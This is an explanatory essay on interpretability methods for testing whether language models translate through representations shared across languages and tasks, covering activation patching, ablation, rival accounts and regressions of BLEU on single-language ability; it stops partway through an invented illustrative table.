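# Do language models translate through representations shared with other tasks? How to test it

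## How a language model comes to translate, and how its insides are examined

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. When the training text covers many languages, the model can usually translate between them, although nobody built a translation component into it. How it does so is an open question in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. The model might convert a French sentence into an internal representation that it also uses for answering questions or continuing stories, and then produce German from that representation. Or it might use mechanisms specific to translation, perhaps even to translation from French to German. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues proposed the interlingua hypothesis, that models translate through a shared representation, in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026).

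The answer affects how much work it takes to understand a model. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) point out in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* that shared representations would let a single analysis cover every language. Language-specific computation would require a separate analysis for each language. The same holds for tasks, since findings about a component studied while the model judges grammar apply to translation only if translation uses that component too.

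### From a prompt to the next token

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers. Software first splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Brinton and colleagues ran their experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A layer adds to the vectors and does not overwrite them. At each token position there is therefore a running sum, the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and writes to. Within one layer the vector $x_t$ at position $t$ changes in two steps:

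$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{FF}(x_t)$$

Attention heads carry out the first step. Each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all. The second step is the feed-forward block, a small network that transforms the vector at one position using only that vector. Information from the source sentence can therefore reach the position where the translation begins only through attention heads, which is why so many of the experiments concentrate on them.

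After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to pick the next one.

### A prompt with two examples

Users can get a translation from such a model without any instruction, by showing it a pattern. The following two-example prompt has the layout that Brinton and colleagues used:

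```
English: The shop is closed on Mondays.
French: Le magasin est fermé le lundi.
English: My sister lives near the station.
French: Ma sœur habite près de la gare.
English: The soup is too hot.
French:
```

A good continuation is "La soupe est trop chaude." To produce it, the model must work out from the examples that each French line restates the English line above it, rather than answering it or continuing a story. It must use the meaning of the last English line and ignore the shop and the sister. It must also know that *soupe* is feminine, which isn't in the English sentence, so that it uses the adjective *chaude*.

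The prompt thus gives the model both content (a certain soup is too hot) and a task signal (what to do with the content and which language to write in). An experimenter can change the content alone by replacing the soup with a train, or change the task signal alone by replacing the French lines and labels with German ones and keeping the last English sentence. Both the content and the task signal have to be available at the final colon, where the model predicts the first French token.

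### Direct, transfer and interlingua

Decades ago, engineers who wrote translation rules by hand had to make the same choice deliberately. Hutchins (1982), in *The Evolution of Machine Translation Systems*, dates large-scale work on direct systems to 1956–66 and the development of transfer and interlingual designs to 1966–75.

The English sentence "I like the soup" translates into Italian as "La zuppa mi piace", in which the soup is the grammatical subject. A direct system replaces the English words with Italian ones from a dictionary and then fixes the word order, and every part of it is specific to that language pair. A transfer system analyses the English sentence into a grammatical structure, applies an English-to-Italian rule that turns the object of *like* into the subject of *piacere*, and generates Italian from the new structure. An interlingua system analyses the English sentence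 into a record of who likes what, in a notation that belongs to neither language. It generates Italian from that record, which carries no trace of the source language, so it needs no rule for turning English structures into Italian ones.

The interlingua was attractive because it reduced the number of programs needed to translate among many languages. Direct translation among $n$ languages takes $n(n-1)$ programs, one for each ordered pair, while an interlingua takes $2n$, an analyser and a generator for each language. For six languages, that is 30 programs compared with 12. But the interlingua must represent every distinction that any of the languages might need, and designing one by hand proved very hard.

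### Interlinguas built into neural systems

Neural networks removed the need to design the notation, since training could find it. In the translation systems of the late 2010s, an encoder turned the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder wrote the target sentence from them. Several groups tried to make these vectors independent of language.

They judged the results by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then

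$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. If the reference is "the shop is closed on Mondays" and the output is "the store is closed on Mondays", the four shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is about 54. The output "the school is closed on Mondays" also scores 54. BLEU counts words and has no access to meaning, so it is at its most useful as an average over many sentences.

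In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) gave each language its own encoder and decoder and connected them through one shared layer. This layer turned a sentence of any length into 50 vectors, and the decoders received the source only through those vectors. Scores differed slightly from those of separate systems for each language pair. English to French fell from 34.85 to 33.80, and English to Finnish rose from 11.55 to 13.34.

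The harder test was translating between languages the system had never seen paired. The first attempt failed, with a BLEU score below 1 for French and Russian. All the training pairs had English on one side, so the German and English encoders never fed the same decoder, and nothing in training pushed their outputs to agree. Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding examples in which the system had to copy a sentence into its own language. *Multilingual NMT with a language-independent attention bridge* (Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues, 2018) reports the same failure on image captions in four languages. Unseen pairs scored between 0.30 and 1.02 without the copying examples and between 19.50 and 26.46 with them. German to French scored 26.46, still well short of the 38.22 of a system trained on that pair. Two languages can therefore pass through the same layer in incompatible codes, which matters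 for later experiments that find them using the same component.

Lu and colleagues also made an early attempt to use the representation for another task. They trained a classifier to separate favourable from unfavourable Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, using the shared layer's vectors for English reviews, and then tested it on French and German ones. It was right 91.1% of the time in French and 89.2% in German. This was less than three points better than always guessing "favourable", which would have been right 88.5% of the time in French and 86.7% in German.

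Forcing everything through a narrow shared layer made translation worse. In systems for a single language pair, the bridge of Vázquez and colleagues, which compressed every sentence into ten vectors, lowered scores by nearly three BLEU points from English to French and by under one point for most other pairs. Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Study of Inner-Attention-Based Sentence Representations in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that larger bridges improved translation, especially of long sentences, and also improved classifiers trained on the vectors. Smaller bridges did better only when the vectors were used to compare sentences directly, with no further training. The fixed length was itself a weakness, according to *Variable-length Neural Interlingua Representations for Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (2023), because short and long sentences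 got the same amount of space. The system in *Towards Interlingua Neural Machine Translation* (2019) instead kept the encoders separate and added a training penalty for distance between the representations of different languages. It beat ordinary bilingual systems only where training data were scarce.

Other researchers asked how much the languages should share. At one extreme, all languages use one encoder and one decoder. Sachan and Neubig (2018), in *Parameter Sharing Methods for Multilingual Self-Attentional Translation Models*, observed that this full sharing often lowers accuracy because the languages compete for a limited number of parameters. Blackwood, Ballesteros and Ward (2018), in *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Task-Specific Attention*, consistently improved on full sharing just by giving each target language its own attention component.

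Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Machine Translation*, gave each language its own encoder and decoder and shared no parameters between languages. Their system beat the fully shared one by 0.40 BLEU on average for the four initial languages, and by 3.28 when they added Russian, but scored 1.39 lower on unseen pairs. To add Russian, they trained a Russian encoder against the existing English decoder, which they had frozen. They then connected that encoder to the Spanish decoder, with which it had never trained, and the combination scored 21.08. So shared parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a common representation.

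*Multilingual Neural Machine Translation With the Right Amount of Sharing* (Purason and Tättar, 2022) compared full, partial and no sharing between languages, and partial sharing did best. Full sharing averaged 39.87 BLEU and no sharing averaged 40.02. The best design averaged 41.06. It had separate modules for Germanic and Romance languages, but all languages shared four of the six encoder layers. The system with no sharing did worst on unseen language pairs.

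It would be easy to conclude from this that engineered interlinguas worked and full sharing did not. Mickus, Vázquez and Attieh (2024), in *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You*, trained six designs on United Nations documents with equal computing budgets, and their average BLEU scores do not support so neat a story:

| Design | Trained on all 30 directions | Unseen directions, training through English | Unseen directions, training through Arabic |
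|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 28.2 | 17.6 | 23.4 |
| Shared encoder, separate decoders | 29.0 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Separate encoders, shared decoder | 24.8 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Nothing shared | 26.6 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| Separate, with one shared encoder layer as bridge | 26.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Separate, with a fixed-size bridge | 26.4 | 11.8 | 13.7 |

The bridges were meant to help with unseen directions, but systems with them did no better there than systems without them. The best design overall uses the same parameters to read all languages and separate parameters to write each one. However, it leads full sharing by only 0.8 points in the first column, less than the fully shared scores varied between training runs. Some language-specific parts therefore helped slightly, provided they were in the right place.

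A decoder-only language model resembles the fully shared systems in that every language uses the same layers. It differs in that most of its training text is ordinary prose with no translation beside it, and no layer is designed to be an interlingua. If the model does contain an interlingua, researchers have to find it by experiment.

### Patching and ablation

An activation is a vector of numbers inside a model, such as the output of one attention head at one position. Reading an activation shows what information is present at that point in the computation. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes.

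Activation patching moves an activation from one run of the model to another. For example, an experimenter can run the model on the prompt about the soup and store the output of one attention head at the final colon, then run it on the same prompt with "The train is late" as the last English line and insert the stored output at the final colon. If "La soupe est trop chaude" becomes more probable, that head was carrying some of the content. The change in probability is called the head's indirect effect because the input text stays the same and the influence runs through the head. Patching one head replaces a single contribution to the residual stream. Patching the stream itself is a much larger intervention, because it replaces everything that layers up to that point have added at that position, and every later layer receives the new version.

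Ablation disables a component instead. Experimenters hold one head's output at its average over many translation prompts, translate a few hundred sentences, and measure how far BLEU falls. Some set the output to zero, which is simpler but may give later layers an input unlike any in training, so that some of the damage comes from the unusual input. Using the average avoids most of this problem. It keeps what the head contributes to every prompt and removes what differs between prompts, so if all the prompts in the average ask for French, the part of the output that signals "write French" may survive the ablation, while the part that distinguishes a sentence about soup from one about trains disappears.

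## Stating the rival accounts so that they predict different results

According to the interlingua hypothesis, a model translates in two steps. It converts the source sentence into latent features, which are directions in its activations that represent aspects of meaning and grammar, and then generates the target sentence from those features. Brinton and colleagues drew on the "stages of inference" picture of Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in which the first half of a model's layers builds increasingly abstract representations of the text and the second half uses them to choose the next token. A model that already handles single languages this way needs little else to translate English into French, because it can process English and generate French the same way it does when it isn't translating.

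Brinton and colleagues derive three predictions from this:

1. Ability in the source language and ability in the target language should together predict how well a model translates between them, with no extra term for the combination.
2. Some internal representations should affect the output both when the model translates and when it works in a single language.
3. Further training on ordinary text in a weak language should bring much of the improvement in translation that parallel data would bring, provided the model already handles the other language of the pair.

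Brinton and colleagues also qualify the claim in two ways. First, it concerns a model that has finished training, and they leave open whether the model needed parallel texts during training to acquire the shared features. Second, they expect other mechanisms to exist alongside the interlingua, since Todd and colleagues (2024) had already found components selective for translating words. The hypothesis is therefore about how much of the model's translation ability depends on machinery it also uses elsewhere, so finding one head that serves only translation would not refute it, and finding one that serves two tasks would not establish it. They claim "a large proportion" but set no threshold, which leaves intermediate results open to dispute.

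### Languages, pairs and tasks

A component is language-agnostic if it works the same way whichever language expresses the meaning. It is pair-agnostic if its use does not depend on one particular combination of source and target language. It is task-agnostic if the model uses it in the same way to translate, answer a question, paraphrase or continue a text.

A component that makes French adjectives agree with their nouns, as *chaude* agrees with *soupe*, works only for French, so it isn't language-agnostic. It is pair-agnostic because it helps translate into French from English, Hindi or Turkish. It is also task-agnostic because a story written in French needs the same agreement.

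A head might produce the same output, roughly "restate the last line in another language", for English to French as for Hindi to Turkish, yet contribute nothing when the model judges grammar. Such a head is language-agnostic and pair-agnostic but serves only one task. An experimenter who tested only translation, even across fifty language pairs, would find the head at work in every pair and could easily conclude that the model translates through something universal.

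Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found heads that may fit this description. They compared prompts containing correct example translations with prompts whose "translations" were in the right language but had unrelated meanings. They then looked for heads whose activations, when copied from the correct prompts into the mismatched ones, made the right translation more probable. Adding the average outputs of these heads, together with vectors for the target language, made Google's Gemma-3-12B translate without any instruction or example. The results were similar whichever of 20 translation directions the averages came from, although directions involving Wolof did worse.

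The strongest head's average outputs for different language pairs mostly had cosine similarities between 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. Their similarity to the head's average output on random web pages was close to 0. This could mean that the head does something specific to translation, or only that random web pages seldom call for restating a sentence. The results support the claim that these vectors are language-agnostic and pair-agnostic, but they leave open whether other tasks use them, because the main experiments of Lasnier and colleagues include neither paraphrase nor question answering.

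### Sharing a component without sharing the work

The early neural systems showed that languages can share a layer without sharing a representation, and can share a representation without sharing parameters. How the model uses a representation is a separate question. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, perform at least two different tasks. The estimate is based on splitting the heads' outputs into sparse autoencoder features and checking whether each head's ten leading features were related. If most heads perform several tasks, the same head can easily appear in the results of two experiments for unrelated reasons.

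In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) found that heads can change roles when the instruction changes. Every prompt stated that a small diagram had arrows from X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z. One instruction asked whether a path led from X through Y to Z, and another asked whether there was a direct arrow from X to Z. They changed the output of one head and measured the response later in the model, both in standard deviations. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, a change of one standard deviation in the earliest of three chosen heads moved the last by 0.0107 standard deviations under the path instruction and 0.0238 under the direct-arrow instruction. The effect on the middle head went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

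Mohapatra and Bassett then kept the written instruction the same and edited an early activation, so that the model answered about a different arrow. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the same heads now responded to different facts. The relation between heads also changed, much more in Gemma than in Qwen. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett fitted one linear map from an earlier head's output to a later head's before the edit, and another after it. Predicting with the map fitted to the same condition (before or after the edit), rather than the average of the two maps, cut the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen.

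Conversely, a model can use different heads to do the same work in two tasks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares prompts that describe what a box contains with prompts in which somebody puts an object in it. One group of heads in the first kind of prompt had little overlap with its counterpart in the second, and the two groups acted at different token positions. Yet patching between them recovered the right objects more often than patching any other group did, which suggests that both groups link objects to boxes.

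Two tasks can share both components and the computation those components perform. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares a task about who receives something with a task about the colours of objects, and finds that about 78% of the relevant heads are the same and the process is largely the same. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports a more mixed result for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. The heads and their functions partly overlapped, especially where two languages use the same grammatical operation. The prompts were conjugation exercises, so ordinary sentences might give different results.

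Finding heads that matter for both translation and question answering is a first step. The interlingua hypothesis also requires the model to use the same representation of content in both tasks, and a head can matter for both without that being true.

### Four accounts

Any account of translation has to explain how the content gets from one language to the other and what the task signal consists of. Let $x$ be the source text, $r_S$ the machinery that reads language $S$, and $w_T$ the machinery that writes language $T$. Four accounts of the output $y$ are worth distinguishing.

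- A, general machinery only: $y = w_T(r_S(x), g)$. The model reads and writes as it does in single-language tasks. The task signal $g$ consists of parts that other tasks use as well, such as "restate the line above", which paraphrase needs, and "write French", which any French text needs.
- B, a translation signal: $y = w_T(r_S(x), \tau)$. The content takes the same route as in A, but part of the signal, $\tau$, occurs only in translation.
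- C, a translation mechanism: $y = w_T(m(r_S(x)))$. The content passes through a mechanism $m$ that serves every language pair and no other task.
- D, pair mappings: $y = w_T(m_{ST}(r_S(x)))$. The content stays tied to the source language until a mapping made for that language pair converts it.

C and D also need a task signal, which the formulas omit for simplicity. The remaining difference between them is the subscript on $m$. C needs only one mechanism, while D needs one for each ordered pair of languages, as the old direct systems did.

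A and B are both consistent with the interlingua hypothesis, because in both the representation of content is independent of language and task. C has an interlingua in the older, engineering sense, a representation common to all languages but used only for translation. Brinton and colleagues claim more than that, since they call the feature space task-agnostic. D has no interlingua.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, set up a similar contrast for single words. Under their hypothesis H1, the model represents a concept separately from its language, so it needs one decoding circuit for each output language. Under H2, the two are entangled, so it needs one translation circuit for each combination of input and output language. H2 is account D, while H1 covers A, B and C because it makes no claim about other tasks. Their experiments favour H1, but most of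 them swap activations between translation prompts and so do not distinguish between A, B and C. They also ran a test between tasks, in which a model wrote definitions from concepts it had read in translation prompts.

The table gives each account's predictions for the five kinds of test. Three of the tests have one version that compares language pairs and another that compares tasks.

| Test | A: general machinery | B: translation signal | C: translation mechanism | D: pair mappings |
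|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict BLEU from ability in each language | Works without pair terms | Works without pair terms | Works without pair terms | Needs pair terms |
| Compare activations for one meaning across languages | Similar | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Compare them across tasks | Similar | Similar, plus a signal in translation | Different inside the mechanism | Different inside the mapping |
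| Swap content between translation prompts for different pairs | New content appears | New content appears | New content appears | Output breaks down |
| Swap content between translation and a single-language task | New content appears | New content appears | Fails inside the mechanism | Fails inside the mapping |
| Remove one pair's most important heads, test other pairs | Harm | Harm | Harm | Little harm |
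| Remove them, test single-language tasks | Harm where the task needs the same content | Harm, except from heads that carry only the signal | Little harm | Little harm |
| Train on ordinary text in a weak language | Most of the gain from parallel data | Most of the gain | Most of the gain | Little gain |

A and C have the same entry in every row that involves translation alone, so those tests can count against D but can't distinguish A from C. This is easy to see for swaps between translation prompts. It is less obvious for statistical prediction and for training, where the measurements include single-language ability or text.

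If C is true and the translation mechanism is mediocre, it is equally mediocre for every language pair. A regression of BLEU on ability in the two languages then absorbs the shortfall in its constant term, and adding terms for individual pairs still doesn't improve the fit. Or suppose the mechanism already works well for French and German, but the model translates badly from Xhosa because it reads Xhosa badly. Training on ordinary Xhosa text can then improve translation by improving the model's reading, without changing the mechanism. Brinton and colleagues' predictions about language scores and training data therefore follow from C as well as from A. Only their prediction about representations that matter in two kinds of task can distinguish the two accounts.

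Even comparisons across tasks can fail to detect C if they test the wrong part of the model. The model may use general components to read the input and write the output, with a translation mechanism between them that takes in general features and produces general features. An experimenter who swapped activations before or after that mechanism would see the content carry over between tasks, just as A predicts. Removing components avoids this problem, provided the experimenter has found the components that belong to the mechanism.

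To tell B from C, one can replace the soup in the sentence with a train. If a component used only for translation gives the same output for both sentences, it carries a signal, as B predicts. If its output differs and later layers use the difference, it handles content, as C predicts. Averaging over many prompts also removes whatever is particular to one sentence. The averaged vectors of Lasnier and colleagues could therefore make Gemma translate, but they couldn't supply the sentence's content. The content must have come by another route, which might be general machinery or a translation mechanism that the vectors switched on.

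### How finely to divide tasks

All these predictions depend on how we divide what a model does into tasks, which is partly the experimenter's choice. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the division is hard to make. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a list of ten words followed by a second list, which translated the words into English, gave synonyms or antonyms, or repeated the first list. They then ablated what they call concept induction heads, the heads that do most to copy whole words rather than single tokens. Accuracy fell on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy both English words and random tokens.

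The same measurements can make these heads look specific to translation or not, depending on which tasks the experimenter compares. An experimenter who had compared translation only with copying would conclude that the heads are specific to translation and count the result in favour of C. Including synonyms reverses that conclusion, because the model also needs the heads to restate a word within English. Translating and finding synonyms could be treated as one task, restating a meaning, but the heads aren't specific to that task either, because the model also needs them for antonyms, which don't restate anything.

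Experimenters can avoid this problem by naming the comparison tasks before running the experiment and stating what each rival account predicts for each task. Account A predicts harm only where a task needs the content. Random tokens have almost no content, so the survival of random-token copying is no evidence against A. The survival of English copying is weak evidence at best, because the model can copy English words by meaning or token by token, and Feucht and colleagues found that it still copied them after losing either set of heads.

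The same reasoning applies to a control that Brinton and colleagues used in their search for translation heads. They measured the heads' effects when the correct output was a copy of the source sentence, and found much smaller effects than in translation. This shows that the heads do not simply favour any output that matches the source, but they could still serve tasks other than translation. Paraphrase within one language is a better comparison, because it requires restating the content without changing language. If removing the heads harms paraphrase as much as translation, that is evidence against C.

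A comparison task can also overlap with translation only because both require similar output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both require a yes or no answer, and acknowledges that the heads they share might handle the answer rather than the evidence. English-to-French translation and French paraphrase pose the same problem, because removing a head that helps to write French would harm both. An experimenter should add a task that shares only the reading of English with translation, such as answering English questions about English text. If removing a head harms both translation and this task, the harm is harder to attribute to French alone.

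Dividing tasks very finely brings the opposite danger, that shared heads will look specific to one task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Searching separately on each relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets contained a common core that worked across relations, and much of the apparent specificity came from different uses of that core. Similarly, different top-ten lists of heads for English-to-French and English-to-Hindi would not show that each pair has its own mapping. The experimenter still has to remove one pair's heads and test the other pair.

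The size of the components matters as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. For each task they found a circuit, a set of components that matter for the answers, and removed it. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the accuracy that the model loses on task $i$ when it loses the circuit for task $j$. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $i$ is

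$$\mathrm{gap}_i = \Delta_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_{ij}.$$

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit does about as much harm as removing another task's. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find them. When they consisted of single neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit did far more harm than removing another's. But those circuits varied between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for circuits made of the larger components.

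Almost any mechanism looks task-agnostic if the units being compared are large enough, and task-specific if they are small enough. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that every feed-forward block belonged to the circuit for every task it examined. Leaving out the part common to all tasks cut each circuit by at least half but did not change the ranking of which circuits overlapped most. An overlap between translation and grammar judgement therefore means little without a comparison to the overlap between tasks chosen to have nothing in common.

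The specificity gap suits translation well because it holds the task fixed and varies the components, so nobody has to decide how many points of BLEU are worth one point of accuracy. Suppose that removing the ten leading heads for translation lowers BLEU by 8 points, while removing the ten leading heads for grammar judgement lowers it by 2 and removing ten for question answering lowers it by 3. The gap is 8 minus the average of 2 and 3, or 5.5 BLEU. If experimenters add paraphrase and find that removing its heads lowers BLEU by 7, the gap falls to 4, so they should fix the list of tasks before they compute it.

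## Predicting translation quality from ability in each language

Brinton and colleagues' first prediction was that ability in the two languages predicts BLEU without a term for the language pair. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and on Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

They used 18 languages: Arabic, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Persian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Ukrainian. These make 306 ordered pairs. For each pair they prompted the model with two example translations from FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, and computed a BLEU score $t_{ST}$ for source $S$ and target $T$. Let $l_S$ and $l_T$ be the model's scores in the two languages on some single-language test. The linear model is

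$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T$$

and the bilinear model adds a product term:

$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T + \beta_{ST}\, l_S l_T.$$

Brinton and colleagues reasoned that if translation relied on machinery for particular pairs, the second equation should predict BLEU better than the first.

### Measuring ability in one language

The measure closest to what a language model learns in training is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

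$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tests only one part of grammar, agreement, in 101 languages. It takes sentences from grammatically annotated collections and changes one word so that the subject and verb (or participle) no longer agree, as in "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The test is easy in large languages, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averages 96.2% on the most common tenth of the languages. Brinton and colleagues, who sampled 200 pairs per language, therefore also used the margin, the average of $\ln p(\text{correct}) - \ln p(\text{incorrect})$, which can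 keep growing after accuracy reaches its ceiling.

Their last measure was accuracy on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (*Global MMLU*, 2024) made it by translating an English test into 41 other languages.

The measures differed enormously in how much of the variance in BLEU they explained ($R^2$):

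| Ability measure | Llama, linear | Llama, with product | Aya, linear | Aya, with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| MultiBLiMP accuracy | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| MultiBLiMP margin | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| GlobalMMLU accuracy | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

With GlobalMMLU, the linear model's predictions were off by an average of 2.91 BLEU points for Llama and 3.56 for Aya. The product term was not statistically significant for any measure in either language model, whether or not English was included. Adding it increased $R^2$ by at most 0.0038.

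Brinton and colleagues also fitted BLEU without any single-language test, on a larger table of 24 languages and 552 ordered pairs. They gave each language one value as a source and another as a target:

$$t_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_S$ is how much better or worse than average the model translates from $S$, and $\beta_T$ is the equivalent for translation into $T$. These terms explained 93.2% of the variance for Llama and 87.9% for Aya.

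The target language mattered more than the source. Average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages for Llama, and 3.9 times as much for Aya. In the GlobalMMLU regression, the target coefficient was 2.98 times the source coefficient for Llama and 1.67 times for Aya. Brinton and colleagues suggest that extracting meaning may be easier for models than writing fluently, but they warn that BLEU itself might produce the imbalance.

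### Why the product term is the wrong test

If a model has the same GlobalMMLU accuracy in Portuguese and Polish, both regression equations must predict the same score for Spanish to Portuguese as for Spanish to Polish, whatever the coefficients. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their vocabulary and grammar, and a mapping specific to that pair might exploit this, but the product $l_S l_T$ contains no information about it. The estimated coefficient on the product term could therefore be zero even if the model had an excellent mapping specific to Spanish and Portuguese.

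A large product term would not have refuted the interlingua hypothesis either, because reading and writing can combine by multiplication even if no component is specific to a language pair. For example, if reading preserves 80% of the content and writing expresses 90% of what it receives, 72% survives. Brinton and colleagues found that a purely multiplicative formula, one source value times one target value, also reconstructs the BLEU table well (about 90% for Llama and 83% for Aya, on their measure of fit), and they count this as support for their view.

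Additive and multiplicative models are hard to tell apart when accuracies are close to 1. For accuracies of 0.95 and 0.98, the product is 0.931 and the sum minus one is 0.930. Even if BLEU were exactly proportional to the product of two MultiBLiMP accuracies, the linear model would fit it almost perfectly over most of these languages.

The source-plus-target formula is a better test of additivity. It fits separate terms for each language as a source and as a target, so any effect specific to a language pair has to appear in the residual. The residual accounts for only 6.8% of the variance for Llama and 12.1% for Aya, but its typical size is still about a quarter of the standard deviation of BLEU for Llama and about a third for Aya. However, $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_T$ are estimated from the BLEU scores themselves, so the high $R^2$ shows that translation scores are nearly additive, not that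 the model uses the same abilities outside translation. The argument for that connection depends on the regressions, mostly on GlobalMMLU.

### What GlobalMMLU and perplexity measure

GlobalMMLU accuracy and BLEU may rise together because both rise with the amount of text the model saw in a language. Singh and colleagues found that exam accuracy is lower in languages with fewer resources. *M-GATE* (2026) compares language models' translations of the same sentences into 29 languages, and finds a correlation of 0.86 between a language's average score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The logarithm of that share therefore explains 74% of the variance in average scores. This is about as much as exam accuracy explained for Llama's BLEU scores, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because *M-GATE* averages over each target language.

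Grammar scores show the same pattern. The MultiBLiMP margin rose with a language's frequency in Common Crawl in the large multilingual models that Jumelet and colleagues analysed, but not in a family of small single-language models, each trained on about the same amount of text.

Under the interlingua hypothesis, more Turkish text improves translation by making the model better at Turkish. But more Turkish text on the web usually also means more Turkish text with a translation beside it, which could train pair-specific mappings directly. The regression gives the same result under both explanations. A fairer test would compare languages with similar amounts of training text and check whether the model translates better in those where it also answers more exam questions correctly.

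Treating GlobalMMLU as a single-language test has another problem. Singh and colleagues had people review a sample of the original English questions and found that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, most of it Western. A model that answers a Turkish question about American history probably learned the answer from English text and must connect the question to it. GlobalMMLU scores may therefore predict translation quality partly because answering some of the questions involves something like translation.

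Google Translate was also used to translate the questions, and people then corrected some of them. Singh and colleagues list no human translations or edits for Greek, Hebrew, Dutch or Polish. In languages that are hard to machine-translate, garbled questions could lower a model's exam score.

Perplexity avoids these problems but predicted almost nothing. This is probably because perplexity per token doesn't measure the same thing in different languages, rather than because translation doesn't reuse the machinery of language modelling. Tokenizers split text in some languages into many more tokens than in others. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a 10-token English sentence an average probability of 1/4 each, and those of its 40-token Hindi translation an average of 0.6. Perplexity is 4 for the English and about 1.7 for the Hindi, so the model appears to be better at Hindi, even though it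 gives the whole English sentence a much higher probability, about one in a million compared with one in 750 million for the Hindi.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports that GPT-2, which trained on English, had better perplexity per token in Russian than in English, Chinese or Arabic. Yet its MultiBLiMP accuracy was 0.97 in English and 0.43 in Russian, worse than guessing. When judged by the total log-probability of each sentence, GPT-2 did best in English. Brinton and colleagues could repeat their regression with sentence totals, since FLORES has the same sentences in every language. This would remove the distortion from token counts, but other problems would remain. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) points out that one Spanish sentence can have two correct English translations with different probabilities, so the choice of translation can decide which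 of two models looks better.

Perplexity's failure to predict translation quality is so far weak evidence against the hypothesis. But perplexity would have given the hypothesis its most direct support, and it has given none.

### Separate translators can produce additive scores

Account D, on which a model has a separate mapping for each pair of languages, requires pair terms only if the quality of a mapping depends on something other than the two languages taken separately. An invented example shows how the quality might depend only on each language separately.

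Four languages, W, X, Y and Z, have 8, 4, 2 and 1 units of text. The amount of parallel text for a pair is the product of the two sizes, so W and X have 32 units and Y and Z have 2. An engineer trains a separate translator for each of the 12 directions, and the translators share nothing. One unit of parallel text gives a BLEU score of 10, and each doubling adds 3 points. A language model trained on the same languages scores higher on an exam in the larger ones. All the numbers in this table are invented:

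| Source language | Exam accuracy | Into W | Into X | Into Y | Into Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70% | – | 25 | 22 | 19 |
| X | 60% | 25 | – | 19 | 16 |
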